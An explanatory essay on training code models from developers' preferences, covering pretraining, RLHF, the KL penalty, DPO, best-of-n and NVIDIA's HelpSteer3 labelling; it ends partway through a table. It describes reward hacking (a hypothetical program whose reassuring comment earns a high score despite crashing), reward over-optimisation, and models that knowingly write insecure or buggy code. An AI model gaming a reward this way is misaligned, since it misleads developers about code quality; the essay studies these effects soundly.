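# Training code models on developers' preferences, and whether AI feedback can replace the human raters

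## What does a code model know before anyone rates its code?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. Source code is text, so such a model can learn to write programs. Coding tools like GitHub Copilot and Claude Code run on these models. Kadam (2026) notes in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies, that language models now write a large share of new code.

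Companies train code models in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text or code across an enormous collection of files. All later training is called post-training and is meant to shape how the model behaves. It includes training on people's judgements about which of two programs is better. How much these judgements can add depends on what the model has already learned without them.

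### Pretraining on public code

A model reads a file as a row of tokens, short chunks such as a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model so as to lower this sum:

loss = − Σ log p(token *t* | all tokens before *t*)

The training loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that programmers actually wrote, whether or not the program works. Suppose that in some situation seven in ten programmers forget to close a file after reading it. The model with the lowest possible loss then gives a probability of 0.7 to code that leaves the file open. A model that always closed the file would have a higher loss.

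OpenAI's Codex, the model family behind the first version of Copilot, is the classic example. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe how they gathered 179 GB of Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub. They dropped files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 GB. Those filters catch junk. They don't catch bad programming. The resulting model solved 28.8% of HumanEval, a set of 164 small hand-written problems with automatic tests, where the general-purpose GPT-3 solved none. (That is history: by late 2025 the best models were above 95% on the same problems, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).)

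In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic analyzer over 4.4 million public Python functions, and it flagged 4.98% of them. Over half of the problems it reported were bad practice, such as opening a file without stating its encoding, and about a fifth of the flagged functions had security problems. The team then further trained one copy of a small existing model on all the functions and a second copy on only the unflagged ones, and had both write the same 551,000 functions. The analyzer flagged 5.85% of the first copy's output and 2.16% of the second's, while their HumanEval scores were nearly equal (51% and 50%). So flawed training examples led to more flawed output. But the same analyzer filtered the training data and checked the output, so the result covers only the faults that its rules describe. The second copy also still wrote flawed functions,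 although it saw no flagged ones in this round of training. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, 2026), a review of 114 papers, treats training data as one of several causes of defective code, along with the model's design, its later training, the prompt and the sampling method.

A model can also carry better information than its output suggests. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, took 16,899 one-line bugs from Java projects, each with its later fix, and gave small open models the code that came before the line. The models reproduced the buggy line far more often than the fixed one, even in cases where only the fix had been in their training data. Yet when the researchers compared the least probable token in each version, that token had the higher probability in the fix for 68% to 79% of the pairs. Other ways of reading the probabilities gave weaker or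 opposite answers, so I wouldn't

 put much weight on the exact figure, but the gap between what these models write and what they can tell apart turns up again in much larger ones.

*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) makes a more optimistic case for pretraining. It argues that for code, predicting the next token is unusually close to the real goal, because compilers and tests expose broken programs, which then tend to get repaired. That seems right for whether a program runs at all, but compilers and tests help much less with a slow loop or a security hole, which can stay in a public repository for years without causing a compiler error or failing a test.

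### The Codex observation

Chen and colleagues tested directly whether their model wrote the best code it could. For each of 30 HumanEval problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug that let the code run without an error but give a wrong answer. Then they put three solved examples before each new problem. The examples were correct in one condition and contained the subtle bugs in the other.

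Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples. The gap grew with model size, and explicitly telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Chen and colleagues called this misalignment, meaning that the model gives answer B where the user would prefer A, although it can give A and can tell when the user wants A and when B. A model that lacks the skill to give A is incompetent rather than misaligned. They also considered whether the model did worse only because the prompts were unusual, but thought this unlikely to matter much, since GitHub is full of poor code and the bugs were of a common kind.

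That 2021 model had no preference training, but the tendency persists five years later in models that have had a great deal of post-training. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed code from real C and C++ projects at places where a memory-safety flaw had once occurred, then asked coding agents (models that can open files, edit them and run commands) to fill the gap. They varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When it was insecure, the share of secure solutions fell by an average of 35.4 percentage points across five models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. A general reminder to follow good security practice raised those two figures to 100% and 68%, which narrowed the difference but did not eliminate it.

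When the researchers asked three of the agents to review their own flawed code, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, they cited similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. A model's explanation of its own choices is weak evidence, and developers often want new code to match the project's style. Still, the agents could usually spot the flaw but didn't use that ability while writing.

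Not every experiment finds the effect. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, showed models either the vulnerable or the patched version of 200 functions, and the patched versions did not lower the rate at which the models reproduced vulnerabilities. The experiments differ a good deal in design, and a bad example may have an effect only when it looks like a template for the new task. This would fit the result from Sun and colleagues, who saw only small and inconsistent changes when the neighbouring flaws were of a kind that didn't apply to the new task.

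### Showing the model good code, or choosing it

Supervised fine-tuning, usually the first step of post-training, shows the model what good code looks like by training it on prompts paired with good answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it counts only the tokens of the answer. For Codex, the team collected about 10,000 problems from programming contests and interview sites and about 40,000 from open-source projects. They discarded the problems that the model failed to solve in 100 attempts and trained it on reference solutions to the rest. The share of HumanEval problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 28.8% to 37.7%.

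This still trains the model to imitate programmers, but a better-chosen group of them. Somebody has to supply the good programs, and Chen and colleagues remarked that it is "notoriously difficult for most humans to write bug-free code". A demonstration also shows the model one acceptable answer without marking any other answer as worse.

Another result in the same paper suggests a way around this. The fine-tuned model solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt. Given 100 attempts per problem, it produced at least one passing solution for 77.5% of them. Choosing the attempt to which the model assigned the highest probability, averaged over tokens, solved only 44.5%. The model could often write a passing program, but its probabilities were a poor guide to which attempt would pass, so choosing well would take a better signal.

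People can often supply that signal more easily than they can write the program. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a core intuition behind the method, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. For Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses from the model. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts Meta's reasoning that annotators can judge answers that are better than any they could write themselves, so their own writing skill no longer limits the model. The two responses, labeled with the annotator's choice, form a preference pair. Because the label is relative, the pair can teach the model which program is less wrong even when both are wrong.

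*The Future of Facts* (2026) gives a few reasons why checking an answer should be easier than producing one. Recognising a name on a list is easier than recalling it. A yes-or-no verdict is a single small decision, while a written answer takes a long chain of decisions, any of which could be wrong. For some problems, checking also takes less computation. Multiplying two large primes to check a factorisation, for example, is much faster than finding them.

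The advantage has a limit that matters for code. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that the reassuring findings come from checking a solution against a given standard. "Returns the right number" is such a standard, but "is good code" isn't one until somebody defines "good".

### Four kinds of quality

Kadam adapts an international standard for software quality, ISO/IEC 25010, into four dimensions. Correctness means the program does what it should. Readability and maintainability form one dimension, which covers naming, structure and how easily another developer can change the code. Efficiency is the time and memory the program uses, and security is the absence of weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

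Take a function that should return the email addresses of a list of users, without duplicates:

```python
def f(db, a):
    r = []
    for x in a:
        q = "SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = '" + x + "'"
        for y in db.execute(q):
            if y[0] not in r:
                r.append(y[0])
    return r
```

A test with two ordinary names passes. But the function sends a separate query for every name, and it compares each address with all those already found. For 10,000 different addresses that comes to almost 50 million comparisons, where a better data structure would need about 10,000 lookups. The names `f`, `a`, `r` and `x` give a reader no help. Worst, the function pastes the user's name straight into a database command. Somebody who enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name gets every address in the table. This is SQL injection, one of the commonest security faults that Improta and colleagues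 found in public Python code, and the repair is a single line that passes the name to the database separately. (The same line also breaks on a user called O'Brien, so the function isn't even fully correct. The test just didn't include him.)

In practice, too, models can do well on one dimension and badly on another. On one benchmark built from real repositories, Kadam found that current frontier agents write working but insecure code on about four tasks in ten. Across thirteen current models, security and maintainability improved with general capability, but efficiency did not.

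### What a machine can check

Running the code settles some of this. Tests compare outputs with expected ones, but only for the cases someone thought to include. A profiler can measure speed if used with care. One study in Kadam's review found that clock time varied by 12% between runs of the same program, while the count of processor instructions varied by only 0.03%. A security test can attack the program, for instance by sending it the hostile name above and checking whether it leaks addresses.

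Other tools analyze code without running it, and they are less reliable than their precise output suggests. On one set of generated programs, the security analyzer Bandit flagged between 28% and 46%, while CodeQL, another analyzer, flagged between 9.1% and 17%. Readability is even harder to measure automatically. In a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human and AI-written functions, standard complexity scores carried little information beyond the length of the code, and human evaluation remains the reference for readability. It takes judgement to decide whether `f` is a bad name, whether a clever one-liner is better than six plain lines, or whether a function solves the user's actual problem or just the one they typed. The case for human feedback is strongest where such a judgement is, in a phrase that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes, "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize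 and automate."

A training signal for code could come from three sources. People can compare programs, and their choices can train a reward model that then scores new programs in their place. An AI rater, a model with instructions on how to judge, can make the comparisons instead. Lambert reports that many new projects already skip human data and use such AI feedback because good human data is so hard to get. Or the code can be run against tests, and the model earns a test reward when the code passes. In 2021, Chen and colleagues imagined a mixture, with human labellers using tests, formal verification and tools built from the code models themselves.

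For the function above, automated tests with a large input and a hostile one would expose two of the faults, but no test would catch the poor names. A good developer could see all the faults but can't read every program that a training run produces, whereas an AI rater can. Experiments are needed to show whether the AI rater would pick the same version as the developer, and on which of the four dimensions.

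## How do people's choices between programs change the model?

A code model has to know common mistakes to fix them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization* that when the model writes its own code, it should still favour the high-quality programming in its training data, which may be rare. Preference training is meant to make it do so.

The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's responses, and researchers use their choices to train a reward model. They then train the first model further, shifting it towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call the model being trained this way the policy, because they treat it as giving each possible response a probability.

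Take a prompt that asks for a Python function to average a list of numbers, and two responses to it:

```python
# A
def average(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)

# B
def average(values):
    if not values:
        return None
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

Given an empty list, A divides by zero and crashes, while B returns `None`. They agree on every other list, so both pass any test suite that doesn't include an empty one. Suppose the starting model writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, ignoring other programs for now.

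Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the template for RLHF in language models. They built InstructGPT from OpenAI's GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts, and ranked the model's responses to about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning needed only about 31,000 prompts, without human answers or rankings, because the reward model supplied the scores. Very little of the data was code, but the procedure does not depend on the subject.

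### Turning choices into scores

The responses that people compare should come from the policy itself or a closely related model. Lambert points out that different models tend to write differently, and a comparison between two programs that the policy would never write provides little information about the ones it does write. For InstructGPT, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four contains six preference pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so this was an efficient way to collect many pairs.

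The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. The team removes the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, and puts in one that produces a single number. No rater ever says what that number should be. Raters only say that B is better than A, so the training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which, as Sun, Shen and Ton recount, people have used since the 1950s to rate players in board games and sports. Each program is like a player, and each label is like the result of a match:

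probability that a rater chooses B over A = σ(r_B − r_A), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Say that early in training the reward model gives A 0.4 and B 1.2. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the reward model predicts that a rater will choose B 69% of the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

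If the rater chose B, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater chose A, it is −log 0.31, or 1.17. Each training step adjusts the reward model slightly to lower the loss. With more labels in favour of B, B's score rises and A's falls. When the gap between the scores reaches 2.0, the predicted probability of B is 0.88 and the loss for a B label is 0.13. By then, each B label's push towards a wider gap has fallen from 0.31 to 0.12, because the prediction is closer to the rater's choice.

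Only the gap matters. Scores of 100.4 and 101.2 would make the same prediction, so a score means nothing by itself. (Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.)

Some developers would choose A, because a crash is easy to notice, while a stray `None` can cause a confusing failure somewhere else. Python's `statistics.mean` also raises an error on an empty list. If 69 of 100 raters choose B, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.8, and if 88 do, it is lowest at 2.0. The gap therefore measures how reliably raters choose one program over the other, which isn't quite the same as how much better it is. A small improvement that every rater notices produces a wider gap than a serious one that half of them overlook.

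Disagreement of this kind is normal. The contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose labels it had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. It therefore predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have.

### Turning scores into a new policy

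The policy can now train without a person scoring its responses. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Wang, Zhangzeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard formulation for programs, in which each step adds one token to a partial program. The reward usually comes only when the program is complete, which makes it hard to determine which tokens earned it.

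The algorithm behind InstructGPT, proximal policy optimization (PPO), handles this with another model, the value model, which estimates the final score from a partial response. If A scores 0 and B scores 2, the expected score after their shared line, `def average(values):`, is 0.4, because the policy goes on to write B one time in five. The expected score rises to 2 if the next token is `if` and drops to 0 if it is `return`. So PPO raises the probability of `if` at that point and lowers that of `return`. It hardly changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow, because those tokens hardly change the expected score. PPO also limits how far the probabilities can usefully move before the policy writes a new batch of responses.

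If the score were the only goal, the policy would end up writing whatever the reward model rates highest, every time. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write p(y) for the probability that the policy gives to a response y, and p₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to it. Training then tries to maximise

average of r(y) − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero while the policy matches the starting model and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the starting model rarely gave. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. In practice, the reward model's score arrives at the end of the response, while the penalty is spread over its tokens, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)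 describes.

With β = 1, an unchanged policy has an average score of 0.4 and no penalty, so its total is 0.4. A policy that always writes B has an average score of 2 and a penalty of log 5, or 1.61, so its total is 0.39, slightly worse than if it hadn't changed. A policy that writes B 65% of the time does much better than either, with a score of 1.30, a penalty of 0.48 and a total of 0.82.

No other mixture does better, and a short derivation shows why. Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they fit into one:

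average of [r(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y))] = −β × average of log[ p(y) / (p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The expression p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) is the starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the score. Summed over all responses, these products don't come to 1, so divide each by their sum, Z. The result is a proper set of probabilities:

q(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective now equals β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ q). Training can't change the first term. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when p and q are the same, so q is the ideal policy.

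For two programs, Z cancels, and training multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(gap/β). The starting odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. At β = 1, a gap of 2.0 multiplies them by 7.4, to 1.85, which is the 65% above. At β = 0.5, the same gap multiplies them by 54.6, and the ideal policy writes B 93% of the time. At β = 10, it would write B 23% of the time, up from 20%.

In *Lecture 10* of his 2026 course on post-training, Lambert calls q a "reward-tilted reference". The tilt can make a rare program common, but it can't produce a program that the starting model gives zero probability, since zero times anything is zero. This formula describes an ideal, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls PPO one way to approximate it. In a real run, a program has to be sampled before its score can have any effect.

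InstructGPT showed that training on people's preferences can have a large effect. The contractors who labelled its training data preferred the largest version's responses to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. People who had labelled none of the training data favoured the new models at about the same rate. The reinforcement learning for the largest version took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

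### What the penalty prevents

A reward model predicts what raters would say, and it can be wrong. Suppose raters often chose programs with an explanatory comment in the training pairs, and the reward model learned to weight comments heavily. A third program, C, is identical to A except for a comment that it averages any list safely. C still crashes on an empty list, but the reward model gives it a 3, compared with 2 for B and 0 for A. A policy that learned to write C would be reward hacking, or earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

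Suppose the starting model writes C once in a thousand times. With the same scores, the ideal policy writes C about 1% of the time at β = 1, about 3% at β = 0.5, and 99% at β = 0.1. One mistake in the reward model therefore does little harm when the penalty for changing the model is large, but it can determine most of what the policy writes when the penalty is small.

Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) adds that the penalty preserves what the starting model knew. It wasn't enough to do that in InstructGPT, which scored lower than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks of reading and translation. Raising the penalty's weight, β, never fully restored the scores. Mixing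 some ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning worked better.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before its true quality falls. Human labels were too expensive, so the team used a large reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score, used as the measure of true quality, rose and then fell. Larger small models and more pairs raised the peak in the large model's score. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, the small models did little better than chance.

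That paper also found that, at any given distance from the starting model, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same true score. The penalty made a run settle closer to the starting model, so it had about the same effect as stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings. They also used GPT-3 models, but over-optimisation remains a concern. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats their study as its closest predecessor and defines over-optimisation as the stage where increasing the measured reward lowers the true reward.

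More recent work is clearer about where the penalty fails. According to *ARMOR* (2026), a policy can collapse onto a few shortcut responses with little penalty if the starting model already gives them. This follows from the formula, which penalizes only changes in probability. If the starting model wrote C one time in five, the ideal policy at β = 1 would write it 69% of the time. And if the reward is wrong, the penalty limits how far the policy follows it but doesn't correct it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" for this reason, and argues for repairing the reward instead.

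Many current recipes for coding agents have dropped the penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models train without one. In his team's work on agents that use a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero. He thinks the change makes sense because rewards that a program can verify, such as passing tests, are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. That reasoning doesn't apply to a reward model that scores readability, which can still go wrong in the way C illustrates.

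### Skipping the reward model

Classic RLHF is laborious. It keeps several large models running at once and has to generate new responses throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to get from preference pairs to a policy without either, which they called direct preference optimization (DPO). They read the formula for the ideal policy backwards. If a set of scores determines the ideal policy, then a policy also shows which scores it would be ideal for. Take logarithms of the formula for q and rearrange:

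r(y) = β log(q(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z

Z is hopeless to compute, because it is a sum over every possible response. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and Z is the same in both, so it drops out. Put the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy p that is being trained in place of q:

loss = −log σ( β log(p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)) − β log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)) )

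This formula needs only probabilities from two language models, so the policy serves as its own reward model. At the start p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training moves B from 20% to 65% and A from 80% to 35%, with β = 1, the first logarithm is 1.18 and the second is −0.83, so the gap is 2.0. The loss is then 0.13, the same as for the reward model with a gap of 2.0.

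DPO needs no separate reward model, no sampling during training and no reinforcement learning. Its core takes four lines of code. In the original tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it gets no ratings of the programs that the policy starts to write later in training. The loss also depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected programs, which can widen even while the chosen program becomes less likely. Suppose the starting model writes the rejected program, A, 40% of the time, the chosen program, B, 10% of the time, and other programs the remaining 50%. If training cuts A to 1% and B to 5%, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.05. The policy now writes B half as often, and 94% of its output consists of programs that nobody compared. Lambert's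 *Lecture 6* shows a real run in which the gap kept widening while the probability of the chosen responses fell. One remedy is to add an ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) combined supervised fine-tuning and DPO in a single procedure, which matched or beat existing methods on six code tasks.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and related methods show the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had described.

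An early trial on code shows how much the results depend on the pairs. In *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024) had small open models write eight solutions to each of many programming problems, tested them, and paired one that passed with one that failed. Training on about 3,000 such pairs raised the score of CodeQwen1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 82.9% to 87.8% on HumanEval. Training it on only the passing solutions lowered its score to 79.3%, so it evidently learned something from the failed ones. Another model, DeepSeek-Coder, got worse on three of four benchmarks when the team trained it on CodeQwen's pairs. These are modest effects on small models (the gain on HumanEval was eight problems), but they agree with the advice to use the policy's own responses.

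By August 2026, preference optimisation was a standard part of post-training for code models, according to *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026). *SynthCoder* (2025), for example, used DPO to fit a code-completion model to developers' preferences, with β at 0.9. Two general models from late 2025, Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, used DPO or a closely related method as one of several training stages. Lambert considers DPO a path to a good model "but not to the best model", and says most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models.

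### Choosing without training

A reward model can also be useful without any change to the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Suppose the starting model writes A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and the reward model scores B above A. The user then gets B whenever at least one sample is B. The chance of that is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, with four samples and 89% with ten.

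Generating n responses takes n times the computation for every request. Rafailov and colleagues considered this impractical even for moderate n, but they used the method as a strong baseline because its results depend on the reward model and not on how well the reinforcement learning went. On their dialogue task, the gains levelled off at about 128 samples. To avoid repeating the extra computation for every request, a developer can collect the winning responses and fine-tune the policy on them. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and lists Llama 2 and an early Anthropic assistant among the models trained with it.

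Best-of-n stays fairly close to the starting model even when n is large. If no two responses tie, its KL divergence from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten samples and 5.9 for a thousand. But staying close doesn't protect against a bad reward model. Program C, which the starting model writes once in a thousand times, has a 1% chance of appearing among ten samples and a 63% chance among a thousand, and best-of-n selects it whenever it appears. Gao and colleagues saw the true score rise and then fall under best-of-n too.

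### What it means for a model to prefer good code

In the example, saying that the trained model prefers B means that it writes B in response to this prompt 65% of the time instead of 20%. It still writes A about a third of the time. Training didn't add any knowledge about empty lists, since the model could already write both versions. The new probabilities apply to this prompt, and another prompt or different surrounding code can shift them again, as nearby insecure code did for the agents in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*.

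The shift in probabilities also doesn't reveal what produced it. A label records that B is better than A, but not why. B handles the empty list, but it is also longer, opens with an `if`, and contains the word `None`. From this one pair, a reward model could learn to favour any of these features, and so could a policy trained with DPO. More pairs help if the features don't always occur together, for instance if some of the longer programs lose. If the safer program is also the longer one in every pair, no number of labels will show whether the raters cared about safety or length.

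InstructGPT picked up a habit of hedging in much this way. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that this couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions partly caused this. They had told the contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts. The contractors probably rewarded answers that hedged, which taught the reward model to score hedging highly. Lambert lists other habits that pass from labels to models, including writing long answers, using particular kinds of formatting, and favouring responses that begin well. Smaller models seem more prone to such habits. In the 2024 study of over-optimisation in DPO, they relied more on simple features such as length.

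Several teams have tried to make the label more specific for code. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* lists methods that apply feedback to tokens, lines or blocks instead of whole programs, and its own method uses functions that can be tested one at a time. *SkelDPO* (2026) runs each program 50 times to measure its speed, then concentrates training on the fragments that affect performance, so that it reinforces a fast program's variable names less. This approach works when a test or timer can locate the difference between programs, but it is harder to apply when the rater's reason is a matter of taste.

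Models can learn more from labels than the labels directly cover. InstructGPT answered questions about programs more reliably than GPT-3 did, although only a tiny share of its training data was code. The evidence was a few hand-picked examples, and InstructGPT's printed answer about one short function wasn't quite right. Miao and colleagues' results suggest something similar for models trained on code. Their training pairs recorded only that one program passed and another failed, yet the trained model gave different implicit scores to two programs that both failed. The task was to add up the digits of the smallest number in a list and return 0 if the sum was odd and 1 if it was even. One program added up the digits but swapped the two return values. The other never added them up. The first scored 1.05 higher, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that a rater would choose it about 74%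 of the time. A developer would probably agree that the first program was closer to correct, but nobody asked any developers.

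## What do expert developers label, and how is the work organised?

A project that collects developers' preferences between programs has to decide who counts as a developer, what they see and what they should care about. NVIDIA has published one of the fullest accounts of such a project. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 preference pairs, of which 8,857 concern code. The code pairs cover 14 programming languages. Python accounts for 38% of these pairs, and JavaScript, HTML and CSS, which the team counts as one language, account for 23%.

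The prompts are real requests that people sent to ChatGPT by April 2023 and then shared. For each prompt, two of 17 models wrote a response, usually a mix of code and explanation about 2,100 characters long. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, recruited raters with work experience in software engineering, and three to five of them independently judged each pair of responses.

A rater scores each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. The rater then compares the two on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and explains the choice in 10 to 50 words. The scale has no zero, so raters who consider the responses tied must mark the shorter one as slightly better. They can also mark both responses as too bad to compare. Raters may use a search engine but not AI tools, because their labels could then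 reflect a chatbot's opinion instead of their own.

The guidelines don't mention running the code. Some raters evidently did run it, because their comments describe how it behaved, but others may have only read it. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) argues that people often misjudge code they haven't run. Its public website runs both programs and lets visitors try and edit them before voting. It shows neither program until both are ready, so that visitors don't favour the faster model.

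The strength of a preference matters in training. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA multiplied the usual Bradley–Terry loss by the size of the label, *m*, which is 1, 2 or 3:

loss = −*m* log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

When the scores differ by 0.8, the loss is 0.37 for a "slightly better" label and 1.11 for a "much better" one, so one strong preference has the same effect as three slight ones. This gives the reward model some information about how much better a program is, which it wouldn't get from a simple choice between two programs.

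### One pair and three raters

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, the dataset's public description, includes a request for a JavaScript program that scrambles a sentence. The program should reverse the word order, reverse the letters in each word, and then insert the word's first letter between each pair of letters. The first response does all three, but takes the first letter after the reversal, so "cat" becomes "ttatc". If the user meant the original first letter, the result should be "tcacc". The second response skips the last step and returns "tac".

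The raters gave this pair −1, −3 and −2, so they agreed on the winner but not on the margin. Their written feedback on the first program varied more. One comment called the inserted letter a mistake, while another called the code fully correct and noted that the request was ambiguous. A third wrongly said that the program didn't reverse the words or the letters, or enforce the user's limit of 20 words. The final label, an average of −2, is reasonable, but a reward model trained on it gets no information that one of the three comments misdescribed a short program.

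### What the guidelines count as good

NVIDIA's guidelines put overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity. Length and complexity should normally matter only in a tie. For code, raters also had to consider whether the program had enough comments and followed established coding styles. The same score, 3 ("much better"), applies when one response is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, and when the two differ greatly in readability and formatting.

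Another of NVIDIA's examples shows how much depends on such rules. At the end of a long conversation, the user quotes one line of code and asks the assistant to change `<=` to `<`. The first response reprints the whole program with the change made. The second returns only the corrected line:

```python
tasks_B = [task for task in tasks if task < x]
```

All three raters gave this pair −2, in favour of the whole program. One explained that it was "immediately usable", whereas the single line left the user with more work. That is a sensible standard for somebody who copies code out of a chat window. A team that reviews every change might just as sensibly tell its raters to prefer the smallest edit that does what the user asked, here the second response, because a reviewer can check one line quickly.

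The example also has an oddity that the raters couldn't have known about: the quoted line doesn't appear anywhere in the conversation. NVIDIA had replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones from other models, to avoid training on ChatGPT's output, but kept the user's replies, so the user is asking for a change to a program that is no longer there. Wang and colleagues inspected about a hundred such conversations and considered unnatural ones rare.

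The guidelines probably affected the reward models. On RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models favour the better response, a model trained only on the code pairs scored 94.0% when the better response was also longer or more elaborately formatted, but 52.2%, barely above chance, when the worse response was. It also scored only 65.5% on questions about code. A model trained only on the science and mathematics pairs scored 68.5% on the same questions, although it had fewer training pairs and the raters were told to skip tasks that required coding.

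Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's code questions test only correctness, while their raters also had to weigh comments and style. This fits the results, but nobody tested it directly by relabelling the same pairs under different instructions. The team sees the code pairs as a complement to data about correctness. Combining the code pairs with the general and science pairs did seem to help. When the team trained a Llama model against a reward model built from all three sets, its coding score on WildBench, which uses an AI judge, rose from 51.7 to 62.0.

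### How far developers agree

For the code pairs, Wang and colleagues report an agreement of 0.897, measured by quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement here is the squared distance between two raters' scores, so a three-step gap counts nine times as much as a one-step gap. The chance level is the disagreement expected if each rater kept the same mix of scores but assigned them to pairs at random. Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they do no better than chance. A value of 0.897 means the disagreement is about a tenth of the chance level.

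Agreement looks nearly unanimous partly because the team had already removed much of the disagreement. It kept only the three closest scores for each pair, and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart. Suppose five developers give −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3. The team discards the last two scores, and the pair enters the dataset as −2 with three raters in close agreement, although two of the five preferred the other program. This step would make even random scores look more consistent.

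An earlier NVIDIA dataset shows how large the effect can be. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used the same scale and much the same filter, and reported kappa at each stage:

| Stage | Kappa |
|---|---|
| All labels | 0.489 |
| Three closest scores per pair, disputed pairs removed | 0.843 |
| Pairs with an average near zero also removed | 0.878 |

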